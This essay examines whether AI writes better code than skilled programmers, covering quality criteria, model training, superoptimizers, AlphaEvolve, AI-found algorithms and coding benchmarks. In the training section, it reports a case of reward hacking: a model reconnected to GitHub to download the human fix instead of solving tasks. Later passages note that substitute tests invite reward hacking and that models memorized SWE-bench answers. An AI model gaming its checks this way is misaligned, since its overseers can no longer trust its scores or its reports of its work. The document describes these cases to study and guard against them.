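# Whether AI can write better code than skilled programmers: performance, fit to the task and legibility

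## What makes one program better than another

AI code generation is the use of language models, which learn to produce text from huge amounts of it, to write computer programs. In 2021 the best of these models could write short functions. As of late 2026, they win programming contests against the best human entrants and write much of the world's new code. Whether they write better code than skilled programmers is harder to settle, partly because programmers disagree about what good code is. A program can run faster than another but be much harder to repair, or work flawlessly but do something its users didn't want.

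### Code and the people who look after it

Programmers write source code, which is text in a language such as Python, C or Rust, with names and comments that help human readers. A processor can only run machine code, which consists of numbers that stand for tiny operations such as adding two values or jumping to another instruction. A compiler translates source code into machine code, and a good compiler also rearranges the instructions so that they run faster. Some languages instead use an interpreter, a program that carries out the source code directly, usually more slowly. People discuss and change the source code, and hardly anyone reads the machine code.

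A specification states what a program must do, in prose, in tests or in formal logic. A test is a small program that runs another program on a chosen input and checks the output. For example, a test for a sorting function might supply the list 3, 1, 2 and fail unless the function returns 1, 2, 3. Tests catch errors in the cases somebody thought of, but they cannot show that a program works on every input, and projects with thousands of tests still release code with bugs.

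Most software is kept in a repository, which holds a project's files and the history of every change to them. To change the project, someone opens a pull request, which is a proposed change with its own discussion thread. Colleagues comment on it line by line and automated tests run against it, according to *About pull requests* from GitHub, a service that hosts code. The change is merged into the project once it has passed the required reviews and checks. The people responsible for the code are called maintainers, and in some projects only they can write to the repository, according to opensource.guide's *Understanding governance for your growing project*. A maintainer can reject a change that passes every test, perhaps because it repeats something the project already has or because somebody would have to look after it for the next ten years.

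### How a language model learns to program

In the first stage, the model learns to imitate text. Developers feed it text in small pieces called tokens, have it predict each next token, and adjust its internal numbers, or weights, when the prediction is wrong. Code is text, so the method works on code too. *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (2021) reports that OpenAI's general model GPT-3 could turn a short description into a simple Python program, although nobody had trained it specifically for that. OpenAI's researchers then built Codex, a model specialised in code.

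Training data has since grown. The Qwen Team's *Qwen3-Coder-Next Technical Report* (2026) describes training on GitHub code in 370 programming languages, up from 92 for an earlier series. About 600 billion tokens of this code were whole repositories, so that the model could learn how files depend on one another. The team also turned real pull requests into exercises. Each exercise included a description of a problem, the code before the fix, some other files from the project, and the edit that solved the problem.

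A model trained only to imitate people learns their bad habits along with their good ones. The second stage of training, reinforcement learning, uses scores instead of human examples. The model attempts a task several times, an automatic check scores each attempt, and training adjusts the weights to make the choices behind the better attempts more likely. Programming suits this method unusually well because a computer can score a program by compiling it, running it and checking the result. *Reward Engineering for Software Tasks* (2026), a survey of the field, puts such checks in a separate category, "verifiable" rewards, and lists security, readability and human preference among the other possible aims of a reward.

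Work on a whole repository is usually judged by whether it makes the failing tests pass without breaking any that passed before. *SERA* (2026) describes this check for SWE-bench, a widely used benchmark of real bug reports. Training needs more tasks of this kind than people write, so the Qwen Team planted bugs in working projects and kept a bug only if it made an existing test fail and undoing it fixed the failure. This produced roughly 800,000 tasks. Training material seems to be scarce elsewhere too. The KwaiKAT Team's *KAT-Coder-V2.5 Technical Report* (2026) attributes the model's limits less to its size than to a shortage of runnable projects, checkable rewards and good recorded attempts to learn from.

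The tests are the weak point, because if they are thin, a wrong program earns the same reward as a right one. *CodeMidas* (2026) cites earlier work in which researchers wrote extra tests and exposed faulty programs that had passed the original ones. A model can also raise its score without doing what the score was meant to measure, which researchers call reward hacking. The Qwen Team had removed all links to later versions from its training repositories, since those versions contain the human fix, but as training went on, the model learned to reconnect to GitHub and download the fix. The team then blocked any command that combined a repository's address with a download tool. When it read through the model's attempts, it found that the cheating had effectively stopped.

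The company that trains a model partly decides how readable its code will be, because it can reward style as well as results. OpenAI (2025) trained codex-1, the model behind its Codex agent, to match human style and people's preferences in pull requests, and to keep running tests until they pass. Cursor, which sells a code editor, added rewards for coding style when training its own model. The *Composer 2 Technical Report* (Cursor Research Team, 2026) notes that during training the model began leaving long passages of its own reasoning in the code as comments.

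A coding agent is a language model that can read files, edit code, run programs and react to the results. Cursor's agent can also search the project and the web. Whereas an ordinary chat assistant writes its answer and stops, an agent works in rounds, repeatedly issuing a command and using the output to choose the next one. It delivers the final state of the files. Over the course of reinforcement learning, the Qwen Team's model went from an average of 50 rounds per task to 130.

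In one of Cursor's test tasks, a user complains in a couple of hurried lines that a job ends with "failed after 3 attempts" although the second and third attempts succeeded. The code looks fine, and the logs are full of unrelated warnings. The cause is a fault in a build tool, which translated the code in such a way that the error from an early attempt stayed in memory and reappeared at the end. A model could not find this fault by writing code from the description alone, and would have to investigate as a human programmer would.

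### Four standards

ISO/IEC (2023), the international standard for software quality, divides product quality into nine characteristics, including safety, security and compatibility. The debate about AI and programmers is mostly about four criteria, which overlap with these nine.

*Correctness* means that a program gives the results its specification requires. Tests give evidence of correctness for the inputs they try. Formal verification uses a computer-checked proof to show that the program meets its specification for every possible input, but the program can still do the wrong thing if the specification is wrong.

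*Performance* is how fast a program runs and how much memory, energy or hardware it needs. Engineers usually report an improvement as a speedup, the old running time divided by the new one, so cutting a program's running time from ten seconds to five is a 2× speedup. ISO/IEC defines performance against specified limits and conditions. By that standard, a faster program may be no better for users who need an answer within a tenth of a second and already get one.

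*Task fit* is how well a program does what its users and its project need, including needs that nobody wrote down. The nearest official term is "functional suitability", which covers "stated and implied needs". Many needs are implied. When Cursor compared its engineers' real requests with the tasks in public benchmarks, the median request was 390 characters long, compared with 1,185 to 3,055 for the benchmarks, but it led to changes in 181 lines of code, compared with 7 to 10 for two of the benchmarks. These engineers all work for one company and were using a tool they built themselves, so the gap may be smaller elsewhere.

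*Legibility* is how easily a competent person can work out from the code what it does, why it does it, and how to change it safely. The "why" is usually the hard part. For example, a line of code may clearly make a program wait a fifth of a second before retrying a request to a bank. But unless a comment explains that the bank rejects faster requests, a later programmer may delete the wait to speed up the program.

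Cursor's *Composer 2 Technical Report* criticizes coding benchmarks for mostly checking whether the program works, when developers also care a good deal about readability, waiting time and cost.

### One small problem, three programs

Suppose a program has to report whether any item in a list of one million occurs twice. There are at least three standard ways to do it.

The most obvious program for finding duplicates in a list compares every item with every other. For *n* items, that takes *n*(*n* − 1)/2 comparisons, or about 500 billion for a list of a million. A second program goes through the list once and stores each item in a hash table, which computes each item's location from the item itself. Equal items get the same location, so one lookup per item is normally enough to find duplicates. A third program sorts the list within the memory it already occupies. This puts equal items next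 to each other, so the program can find them by comparing neighbours in a single pass.

| Method | Work for one million different items | Extra memory | Effect on the list |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compare every pair | about 500 billion comparisons | almost none | none |
| Hash table | about 1 million lookups | often more than the list itself | none |
| Sort in place, then scan | roughly 20 to 40 million comparisons, depending on the sorting method | almost none | loses the original order |

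At a billion comparisons a second, the first program takes more than eight minutes. Either of the others should finish in about a second or less on the same machine. On an ordinary laptop, the hash table is the natural choice, and comparing every pair looks like a beginner's mistake.

On a small controller with 10 megabytes of memory, a list of a million eight-byte numbers takes up 8 megabytes. A hash table with half its slots free would need another 16, so sorting is the better choice. If the list is in read-only memory, it can't be sorted in place either, and only the beginner's program, which compares every pair, still works. For a list of twenty items, that program makes only 190 comparisons, too few for anyone to notice that it is slower. A hash table is fast only when the items spread out across its slots. Someone who can choose items that all land in the same slot can slow a poorly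 protected table towards the speed of the beginner's program. This is a concern for a public website, but not for a script that one person runs at home.

All three programs are correct, but they may not fit the task. Say the items are customers' names, and the office wants to stop sending people two copies of its catalogue. "Ann Lee" and "ann lee" are different strings, so each program treats them as different customers, as specified, and Ann still gets two catalogues. The sorting program causes another problem if some other part of the system relied on the list being in order of sign-up.

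Ranking the programs by legibility changes the order again, and the result depends on the language. Python has hash tables built in, so the whole check fits on one line, `len(set(names)) < len(names)`, which tests whether there are fewer distinct names than names. C has no built-in hash tables, so a programmer must write one or use somebody else's, and the two plain loops of the slow program are easier to follow. Which program is best therefore depends on the standard, the machine and the reader.

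### Better than which humans, and with how much time

Whether AI writes better code than skilled humans also depends on which humans it is compared with. The comparison could be with a typical professional, the best individual alive, or a team whose members check each other's work. Benchmarks use different comparison groups. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), from the evaluation group METR, timed professionals with about five years of relevant experience, most of them from the world's top 100 universities. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (2026) proposes a representative sample of adults with at least upper secondary education. That sample suits a test of general intelligence, but most people in it could not program at all, so beating them would prove little about coding ability.

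Even professionals fail often. In METR's two main collections of tasks, only 286 of 558 recorded human attempts (51%) succeeded. A model that scores well below 100% on such tasks may therefore still do as well as the humans.

The human may also have AI help. *AppSci-Bench* (2026) tests how well models build AI agents for a simulated business user. For comparison, it set two people to each task with a loose four-hour limit and let them use Claude Code, a coding agent, running Anthropic's model Opus 4.8. The benchmark's own agent, running on the same model, did worse than the stronger of the two people on most tasks, though neither side led on all of them. Two people per task is too few for a firm result, but the comparison tests whether a person adds anything to the model, a question many employers now face.

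The result of a comparison also depends on how much time and money each side has. *PaperBench* (2025) had models and people reproduce the results of AI research papers. OpenAI's o1, now an old model, led in the early hours but made little progress after the first. The people's scores rose slowly at first, perhaps because they were still taking in the paper, and passed the model's after 24 hours. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a reporting standard for tests of AI in chemistry and biology, recommends that evaluators report how much time the human participants had, how much they used, and how their test differed from the AI's. The same details belong in any comparison of AI with programmers. Setting equal costs would change the comparison again, since a professional's pay for one day may cover many runs of an agent, with only the best result kept. With no limit on time or money, the comparison would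 be between the best code people have ever written and the best a machine can find.

Which program is better depends just as much on the setting. A closed exercise has a fixed problem statement, a fixed set of tests and an end, while a live project has users who change their minds, maintainers with their own preferences, and code that has to last for years. Contest results come from closed exercises, but most programmers are paid to work on live projects, so forecasters who predict when AI will take over programming have to decide which kind of work they mean.

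People who expect AI to write better code than skilled programmers base their argument on how quickly programs can be tested. If a computer can test a candidate program in seconds, it can try thousands, and the best of them should beat what one expert finds in an afternoon. They expect AI to do better first in performance, and then in correctness wherever someone can define it exactly.

Sceptics reply that most of the job is finding out what users want and what a project can accommodate. No test measures this, so models get little practice at it. Optimists answer that evidence of these needs appears in discussions, logs and rejected changes, and that a model can read far more of it than a person can.

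Some people think that code tuned only for a score will gradually become too hard for people to follow, since clear names don't improve the score when it measures only speed. Others think this isn't inevitable, because AI models learn from human code, developers can reward readability, and fast code is sometimes short and plain.

Some people would accept unreadable code. They argue that programmers stopped reading their compilers' output long ago, and that tests and proofs can replace reading for AI-written code too. Their opponents answer that compiled programs still have source code a person can read, and that when a program fails, somebody has to understand it well enough to fix it.

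## Why machine search could find faster programs than people do

The argument that machines will write faster programs than people has four premises:

1. For most tasks, better programs exist than the ones people write.
2. A machine can try far more candidate programs than a person can.
3. Cheap verification, meaning a quick automatic check of each candidate, shows which ones are good.
4. Limited memory, limited time and habit keep people from finding the best programs themselves.

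If all four conditions hold for a task, a machine that keeps searching should eventually outperform even an expert. This argument is older than language models, and engineers have tested parts of it since the 1950s. They have mostly tested it on performance, because they can compare two programs that give the same answers just by timing them.

### FORTRAN and the hand coders

Before 1954, almost all programmers wrote machine code or assembly language, which gives each machine instruction a short name. Backus writes in *The History of FORTRAN I, II, and III* that they regarded this as a creative art that needed human inventiveness. He led the IBM team that developed FORTRAN, a language in which scientists could write something close to ordinary formulas and leave the machine code to a compiler. The team feared that nobody would accept the system if its programs ran only half as fast as hand-written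 ones.

The first Fortran compiler took two and a half years and 18 person-years to build. Backus et al. (1957), in *Fortran Automatic Coding System*, reported that the compiled programs were as efficient as they had expected. Backus and Heising (1964), in *FORTRAN*, later wrote that the output usually compared well with hand-coded programs, as long as the user wrote loops with the language's own loop statement and didn't ask for unnecessary computation.

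So a machine could keep up with good programmers in 1957, but this is only weak evidence for the search argument. The compiler mostly applied rules that the people who wrote it had worked out. Its advantage was that it could apply them to every line without tiring. It also could not change the method the user had chosen. If a program compared every pair of items in a long list, the compiler would have produced efficient machine code for a slow method.

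### The sign function in four instructions

A purer test of the argument came in 1987 with the sign function, which returns 1 for a positive number, −1 for a negative one and 0 for zero. On the Motorola 68020, a 1980s processor, a C compiler turned it into nine instructions. Most programmers working by hand needed about eight, and clever ones could do it in six. Massalin used a program called a superoptimizer to find a version with four. *Superoptimizer* (Cox, 2008) explains that the program tries every possible sequence of instructions up to a given length and checks whether each one gives the right answers.

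The four instructions rely on the carry, a single bit that the processor sets when an addition overflows or a subtraction has to borrow. The processor stores −3 as 2³² − 3, or 4,294,967,293, because it has no minus sign. Every negative number is therefore stored as a large positive one, and doubling it causes an overflow. In the table below, A is the storage slot that holds the input, and B is another slot, which can hold anything at the start.

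| Instruction | Input 5 | Input −3 | Input 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Add A to itself | A = 10, carry 0 | A = −6, carry 1 | A = 0, carry 0 |
| Subtract B and the carry from B | B = 0, carry 0 | B = −1, carry 1 | B = 0, carry 0 |
| Replace A with 0 − A − carry | A = −10, carry 1 | A = 5, carry 1 | A = 0, carry 0 |
| Add B and the carry to B | B = 1 | B = −1 | B = 0 |

After the second instruction, B holds −1 if the input was negative and 0 if it wasn't. The third instruction matters only for its effect on the carry. Subtracting any nonzero number from zero needs a borrow, so the carry becomes 1 unless the input was 0. The last instruction doubles B and adds the carry, which gives 0 + 0 + 1 = 1 for the input 5 and −1 − 1 + 1 = −1 for the input −3.

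This program contains no comparisons. The sign function is usually defined by comparing the input with zero, so programmers naturally start from comparisons and then try to shorten the code. Massalin's search did not start from them. The example supports the premise about habit as well as the one about better programs, though it is a single function chosen because the result was striking.

Cox points out that an instruction sequence that passes the superoptimizer's tests usually matches the function, but not always, so a person still has to confirm it by reasoning. For a function of one 32-bit number, a modern computer could instead try all 4.3 billion inputs in about four seconds, at a billion a second. For a function of two such numbers, the same check would take more than 500 years.

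The number of candidates also grows quickly with program length. *A Hacker's Assistant* (Warren, 2008) describes a similar program called Aha!, which could handle programs of only about four instructions on most machines. If there were 100 choices for each instruction, there would be 100 million four-instruction programs, and a machine testing a million a second would get through them in under two minutes. For eight instructions it would need about 300 years. A search for longer programs therefore needs some way to decide which candidates to try.

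### Searching without trying everything

STOKE, which Eric Schkufza, Rahul Sharma and Alex Aiken of Stanford University described in 2013, samples possible programs instead of trying them all. It starts from an existing program and makes random changes, such as replacing an instruction or swapping two of them. It scores each new version on how wrong its answers are and on its estimated running time. STOKE usually keeps a change that improves the score, but it sometimes keeps a worse one, because reaching a better program may require passing through several bad ones. This method, called stochastic superoptimization, can't guarantee the shortest program, but it can handle programs of dozens of instructions. On a multiplication routine used in encryption, it produced code 1.6 times as fast as that of a leading compiler at a high optimization setting, and slightly faster than an expert's hand-written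 assembly.

AlphaDev, which Google DeepMind published in 2023, replaced most of the random changes with learning. It treated programming as a game in which each move adds one instruction, and used reinforcement learning to reward programs that sorted correctly and ran fast. Its program for sorting three items used 17 instructions, compared with 18 in the best human version, and its program for five items used 42 instead of 46. In one place, the human program found the smallest of three values, A, B and C, even though earlier steps had already ensured that B was no larger than C. AlphaDev's program found only the smaller of A and B, which gives the same answer.

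The maintainers of a standard C++ library adopted the new routines. DeepMind reported that the routines made sorting up to 70% faster for five items, but only about 1.7% faster for lists of more than 250,000. Sorting a long list uses these routines for only part of the work, so even a large improvement in a small piece of code may barely speed up the whole program.

### AlphaEvolve

STOKE and AlphaDev work on machine instructions, one small change at a time. A language model can instead propose a coherent change to source code, such as storing the data in a different order. Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2025) introduced a coding agent that combines such proposals with automatic scoring.

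A person first has to supply a description of the problem, a starting program and an evaluator, which is a program that scores candidates. The starting program is typically a naive one, according to *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026). AlphaEvolve then repeats a loop:

- It picks some of the better programs found so far and gives them to a language model, which writes altered versions. *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (2025) compares this step to mutation.
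- It compiles the new versions and runs the evaluator on them.
- It adds the best correct ones to its collection and starts again.

A search that always builds on its current best program can get stuck on one idea. *Adapting AlphaEvolve to Optimize Fully Homomorphic Encryption on TPUs* (2026) explains that to avoid this, AlphaEvolve keeps some variety in its collection of programs, for example by letting several groups develop separately. AlphaEvolve also uses two sizes of Google's Gemini model, the smaller for speed and the larger for depth, according to Google Cloud.

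Google has used AlphaEvolve's results on its own systems. A better rule for assigning jobs to machines recovers on average 0.7% of the company's computing resources. AlphaEvolve also made one of the matrix routines used in training Gemini 23% faster, which shortened the training by 1%, so the routine took up only about a twentieth of the training time. In May, Google DeepMind (2026) reported that AlphaEvolve had cut write amplification in Google's database, Spanner, by 20%. Write amplification is the amount of data the database writes to storage, compared with the amount it was asked to write. Google DeepMind also reported that AlphaEvolve took two days to find better rules for deciding what to remove from a cache, a small store of recently used data. An earlier effort of this kind had taken people months.

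These percentages are small because Google's engineers had already worked hard on the same code. The gains are still useful, since 0.7% of Google's computers is a lot of machines, and the cache result suggests that the search saves much expert time even when the final program is only slightly better. Google opened the system to all its cloud customers in July 2026 (Nawalgaria and Tamulevičius, 2026, *Solve harder problems with AlphaEvolve, now available to everyone on Google Cloud*).

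The gains can be much larger where people have had less time to tune the code. *Finding faster quantum algorithms with agents and formal verification* (Shirobokov, Jaderberg and Babbush, 2026) describes teams of Gemini 4 agents that redesigned programs for quantum computers. Their version of a common routine for computing the arcsine was 290 times as fast. For a simulation of nuclear fusion, they cut the computation required by a factor of 11.8 and the memory from 5,650 error-corrected quantum bits to 4,338. The agents' solutions came with proofs in Lean, a language for computer-checked mathematics, so this search avoids the weakness that Cox noted in the superoptimizer.

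Other successors simplify the search. *AgentDiscover* (2026) omits most of the evolutionary components and lets coding agents largely decide what to try next.

### A sense for code

Some people think programmers are limited more fundamentally by how their minds process code than by a shortage of time. In *Levels of Organization in General Intelligence* (2002), Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on AI risk, suggested that designers could give an AI a "codic modality", or a sense for code. A sensory modality is a sense such as sight, together with the parts of the mind that process it. When people look at a room, their brains turn raw signals from the eyes into edges, surfaces and objects, so they see a chair without having to reason about it. People evolved nothing comparable for code, so a programmer has to work out what a program does from its symbols, holding a few facts in mind at a time.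 An AI with a codic modality might perceive the structure of a program as directly as people see a chair.

*Sensory modality for code*, a post on the forum LessWrong, explains the idea with robot soccer. A camera above the field produces only a stream of signals, which a vision system has to turn into the positions of the ball and the robots before anything can plan a move. The equivalent for code might be noticing at once that two loops in different files do the same work, or that the program never uses a certain value.

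It isn't clear whether today's language models have anything like a codic modality. They read code as tokens, much as they read English, but training on huge amounts of code has made them quick to recognize patterns that a person would need minutes to find. But if they could perceive how fast a program is, AlphaEvolve wouldn't need to run its candidates. Even without special insight into code, a machine can find faster programs than people do if it can test enough of them, as the superoptimizer did. A sense for code would mainly reduce the number of bad candidates it has to try.

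### Faster code and new algorithms

One way to speed up a program is to write better code for the same algorithm, or method of solving the problem. Massalin's sign function and AlphaDev's sorting routines are mostly of this kind. The other is to find a new algorithm, like the hash table that replaces 500 billion comparisons with a million lookups. Better code typically makes a program a few times faster at most, while the advantage of a better algorithm can keep growing with the size of the input.

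In the autumn of 2026, AI systems found new algorithms for several old problems. One of these problems is linear programming, which means finding the highest or lowest possible total when there are limits on the quantities that go into it. For example, a bakery might want to know how many loaves and cakes to make for the highest profit, given its flour and oven time. Airlines and factories solve much larger versions, with thousands of quantities.

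Huiberts explains in *The poly Hirsch conjecture is solved! And strongly poly LP!* that linear programming had lacked a *strongly* polynomial algorithm. In 1979 Leonid Khachiyan proved that an existing algorithm, the ellipsoid method, solves linear programs in "weakly polynomial" time. Its worst-case running time is limited by a polynomial, such as *n*³, in the size of the problem and the number of digits in its data. If the bakery measures its flour to the milligram instead of the kilogram, such an algorithm may need more arithmetic steps, even though the number of products and limits is the same. A strongly polynomial algorithm has a limit on the number of steps that doesn't depend on the number of digits.

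Nobody knew whether a strongly polynomial algorithm existed for all linear programs. The best human results covered special cases. Dadush, Koh and colleagues (2023), in *A strongly polynomial algorithm for linear programs with at most two non-zero...*, solved the problems in which each limit involves no more than two of the quantities, or each quantity appears in no more than two of the limits. On November 24, 2026 OpenAI released an algorithm for all linear programs, which an internal model had found. Rearranging the instructions of an existing program could not have produced it. Kalai (2026), in *The Polynomial Hirsch Conjecture Is False*, lists it among several major advances on linear programming. Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI's AI Disproves the Polynomial Hirsch Conjecture in a 57-Page Preprint*, reports that it answers the ninth problem on the mathematician Stephen Smale's list of great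 open problems.

The check is also different here, because timing a program can't show that its number of steps stays below some limit on every possible input. That takes a proof, and the model could search for one because a computer can check proofs in Lean. According to Faisal, OpenAI put the paper's key claims into Lean.

A better theoretical limit doesn't always make a program faster. On the same day, OpenAI released a second result, about the simplex method, a common way of solving linear programs. The textbook version of the method moves from corner to corner along the edges of a many-sided shape. The new result shows that the number of steps between corners can grow faster than any polynomial, so the textbook version cannot be fast on every problem. Huiberts expects little practical effect, because real simplex software uses many special tricks and doesn't behave like the textbook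 version. This gap between theory and software also makes it hard to say whether an airline would gain anything from the strongly polynomial algorithm.

Sometimes the gap between an algorithm's theoretical and practical speed is enormous. The satisfiability problem asks whether any choice of true and false for *n* variables makes a logical formula true, and the obvious method tries all 2ⁿ choices. In October 2026 OpenAI found an algorithm for a standard form of the problem whose running time grows more slowly than any exponential in *n*, as Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026) explains. This overturned a hypothesis on which researchers had built many other results. But according to ChatGPT's account of the paper, reported in Recht's *Galactus the Devourer* (2026), the new algorithm falls back on exhaustive search until the number of variables reaches a figure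 with about 10²⁵ digits. Computer scientists call such methods galactic algorithms because they are faster only on inputs too large for any computer in this universe.

Subset sum, the problem of choosing some of *n* numbers so that they add up to a given total, is a milder example. The classic method, from 1974, takes about 2^(0.5*n*) steps. The *OpenAI Math Collection* (2026) lists a new algorithm that takes about 2^(0.49*n*). For 100 numbers, that is about half as many steps, but extra work inside each step could easily cancel out the gain.

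### Objections

The algorithm for linear programming suggests that language models can do more than recombine the human code they learn from, because there was no human solution to copy. The same is true of OpenAI's proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, a long-standing question about how well computers can approximate the best solution to a problem. The complexity theorist Dana Moshkovitz had worked on the conjecture for years. *The Mathocalypse* (Aaronson, 2026) reports Moshkovitz's first reaction, which was that the proof reads like the work of "someone who's on psychedelics" and that much of it is unclear.

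A weaker form of the objection may still be right. AlphaEvolve starts from a program that a person supplied and generates candidates with a model trained largely on human code, so it probably first tries the kinds of programs that people would try. A search like Massalin's doesn't have this bias, but it can only find programs a few instructions long.

**No method finds the best program every time.** Computer scientists jokingly call this the full employment theorem for compiler writers. Suppose a compiler could turn any program into the shortest equivalent one. Some programs run forever without producing any output. The shortest such program is a single instruction that jumps back to itself, so the perfect compiler would reduce all of them to that instruction. Anyone could then find out whether a program that produces no output ever stops by compiling it and checking whether the result is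 that instruction. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no program can decide this in every case, so the perfect compiler can't exist, and real compilers can always be improved.

The theorem is correct, but it applies to human programmers as much as to machines. To write better code than people, a machine only has to find a better program than they did, and the theorem doesn't rule that out.

**Good human code is already close to the limit.** Reading 100 gigabytes from memory that delivers 50 gigabytes a second takes at least two seconds, whoever wrote the program. This is a serious objection for code that experts have tuned for years, and Google's savings of around 1% are consistent with it.

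Algorithms have limits as well. Multiplying two *n* × *n* tables of numbers the way schools teach takes about *n*³ steps. Computational Complexity's *Reflections on the lower bound on Matrix Mult* (2026) reports that Google DeepMind lowered the exponent to below 2.37117 in August 2026 and OpenAI lowered it to 2.25 in October. In November, OpenAI proved that 2.25 is the best possible for arithmetic circuits, which use only basic operations such as addition and multiplication. Further search can't improve that exponent, although it might still find faster code for tables of ordinary size. Human mathematicians had worked on the problem for more than fifty years without reaching 2.25.

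Machine search can also improve the hardware that limits a program's speed. AlphaEvolve produced a circuit design so efficient that Google built it into its next generation of AI chips. *Discovering Bandwidth-Efficient Prefetchers to Shrink the Cache Hierarchy* (2026) applies a similar search to prefetchers, the parts of a processor that predict which data a program will need next and fetch it early.

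**Most real tasks can't be verified easily.** This is probably the most damaging objection to the search argument. AlphaEvolve needs an evaluator, and writing one can be most of the work. *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* describes experts who used AlphaEvolve on mathematical problems and spent many months finding the hidden constraints and scoring rules that would lead it to valid solutions. Mathematics should be an easy case, since a solution is either valid or not. Because verification can be this difficult, forecasters such as Ryan Greenblatt treat easily verified tasks separately from other programming work.

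Engineers can partly solve the problem of slow tests. In the work on prefetchers, a full test of one design takes more than a day, so the system, DuoArchitect, tests in three stages and doesn't run the full test on every idea. *Janus* (2026) has language models write faster substitute tests alongside the programs, and corrects the substitutes against real results during the search. Across five areas, it matched the final improvement of an ordinary search with 59.1% fewer real tests.

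Substitute tests also give a model more chances for reward hacking. To guard against a related problem, DuoArchitect restricted what the agent in charge of the search could see, so that the agent couldn't look up the official scores.

Machine search doesn't help when nobody has said what to measure. In the earlier catalogue example, a search would have found the fastest program, but that program would still have sent Ann Lee two copies.

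## Measuring coding ability with tests

Researchers mostly measure coding ability with the same kind of check that guides machine search. They give a model a set of tasks, run the code it writes, and count a task as solved if the code passes tests prepared beforehand. These benchmarks are cheap to run and give every model the same tasks. But their scores are only as reliable as their tests, and in 2026 OpenAI stopped trusting the two best-known benchmarks of work on real projects.

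### One attempt or many

OpenAI's 2021 paper on Codex introduced HumanEval, a set of 164 small Python exercises. Each gives the beginning of a function and a short description of what it should do, such as reporting whether any two numbers in a list are closer together than a given distance. The model writes the rest. Codex solved 28.8% of the exercises with one attempt at each. With 100 attempts, it produced at least one correct answer for 70.2%.

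These two figures are called pass@1 and pass@100. In general, pass@k is the probability that at least one of *k* attempts is correct. To estimate it for a task, researchers have the model make *n* attempts, count the number *c* that pass the tests, and calculate

pass@k = 1 − C(*n* − *c*, *k*) / C(*n*, *k*)

C(*n*, *k*) is the number of ways to choose *k* attempts out of *n*. The fraction is the share of those choices that contain only wrong attempts, so subtracting it from 1 leaves the share with at least one correct attempt.

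Suppose a model makes 10 attempts at a task and 3 are correct. For *k* = 1, the estimated chance that at least one of *k* attempts is correct is 1 − 7/10 = 0.30. For *k* = 5, there are 252 ways to choose five of the ten attempts, and 21 of them use only wrong ones, so the estimate is 1 − 21/252, or about 0.92. Counting the choices this way gives the right answer on average. A simpler formula assumes that every new attempt has a 30% chance of success, which gives 1 − 0.7⁵, or about 0.83. Because the 30% is itself an estimate from only ten attempts, this formula gives estimates that are too low on average.

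The same model could therefore score 30% on a task if it gets one attempt, or 92% if it gets five and only one has to be correct. The higher score matters to someone who can tell which of the five attempts is correct, as AlphaEvolve can with its evaluator. Someone who asks once and uses the answer gets the lower one. Brand and Denain (2025), in *What skills does SWE-bench Verified evaluate?*, recommend watching the single-attempt score because it is closer to what users of coding agents experience.

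### From a bug report to a score

HumanEval's exercises are short and self-contained, and by 2024 the best models could solve nearly all of them. SWE-bench, released in 2023, instead uses real bug reports from 12 Python projects. One task is based on a user's report that Django, a toolkit for building websites, accepted usernames ending in a line break.

Django checks each username against the pattern `^[\w.@+-]+$`, which is meant to allow only letters, digits and a few symbols. In Python, `$` matches at the end of the text and also just before a final line break. The human fix replaced `$` in two places with `\Z`, which matches only at the end.

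A model that attempts this task gets the bug report and the repository as it was before the fix. It has to find the right file and change it. The benchmark then runs two sets of tests, which the model never sees:

- *Fail-to-pass* tests fail until the bug is fixed. Here, such a test would check that Django rejects a name with a line break at the end.
- *Pass-to-pass* tests already pass and must keep passing. They would check, for example, that Django still accepts ordinary names.

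The model solves the task only if its change passes every test in both sets. The change doesn't have to resemble the reference patch, which the human expert wrote.

Some of the original tasks were unfair, so in 2024 OpenAI had experts review 1,699 of them and kept 500, which became SWE-bench Verified. Nearly half of these come from Django. Most of the tasks are small. Brand and Denain report that reviewers expected an engineer who knew the project to fix 39% of them in under 15 minutes and another 52% within an hour. These estimates may be optimistic. When METR had engineers fix four of the "under 15 minutes" bugs, the fixes took 8, 26, 67 and 84 minutes, though it isn't clear how well the engineers knew the code.

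A score also depends on the harness, the software that passes a model's commands to a computer and returns the output. OpenAI's GPT-4o scored 23% in one harness and 33.2% in another, according to Brand and Denain. Comparisons between models are therefore more informative when the models all run in the same harness. Vals AI's *SWE-bench Verified* leaderboard mostly uses one very simple harness, which gives models only a command line.

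### Rising scores and broken tasks

In early 2025, Anthropic's Claude 3.7 scored 62.3% on SWE-bench Verified. By February 2026, the best score had reached 80.9%. By June, Claude Fable 5 had scored 95.0%, according to R&D World (2026). Claude Opus 5 leads the Vals AI table of September 1 with 97.0%. Vals AI no longer runs the benchmark on new models. The improvement is clearest on the harder tasks. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, a leading model of 2025, solved 14% of the 42 tasks that reviewers expected to take one to four hours, while Opus 5 solved 90%.

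These scores are suspiciously high, given that many tasks are faulty. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes an audit of 138 tasks that the company's o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 runs. At least six engineers reviewed each task. They found that 59.4%, or about 82, had faults that made them "extremely difficult or impossible even for the most capable model or human". That is about 16% of the whole benchmark, more than the 5% to 10% error rate Brand and Denain had estimated. Opus 5 failed only 15 of the 500 tasks, so it must have passed at least 67 of the 82 faulty ones.

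Perhaps some of the faults were less serious than the engineers thought. The other likely explanation is contamination, meaning that a model saw a benchmark's tasks or answers during training. SWE-bench's bug reports and fixes are all public, and developers train models on public code. OpenAI had GPT-5 question three other models about each task for up to 15 turns to find out what they remembered. All three had memorized parts of the benchmark. Google's Gemini 3 Flash wrote out the username problem and its `\Z` fix when given only the task's ID. OpenAI didn't test Opus 5, which came out later.

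Memory can help a model pass an otherwise unfair test. In another Django task, the tests require a new setting named `edit_only`, which the task description doesn't clearly ask for. GPT-5.2 recalled in its written reasoning that Django had added the setting around version 4.1, and decided to include it. A skilled programmer who had never seen that version would probably have failed the tests.

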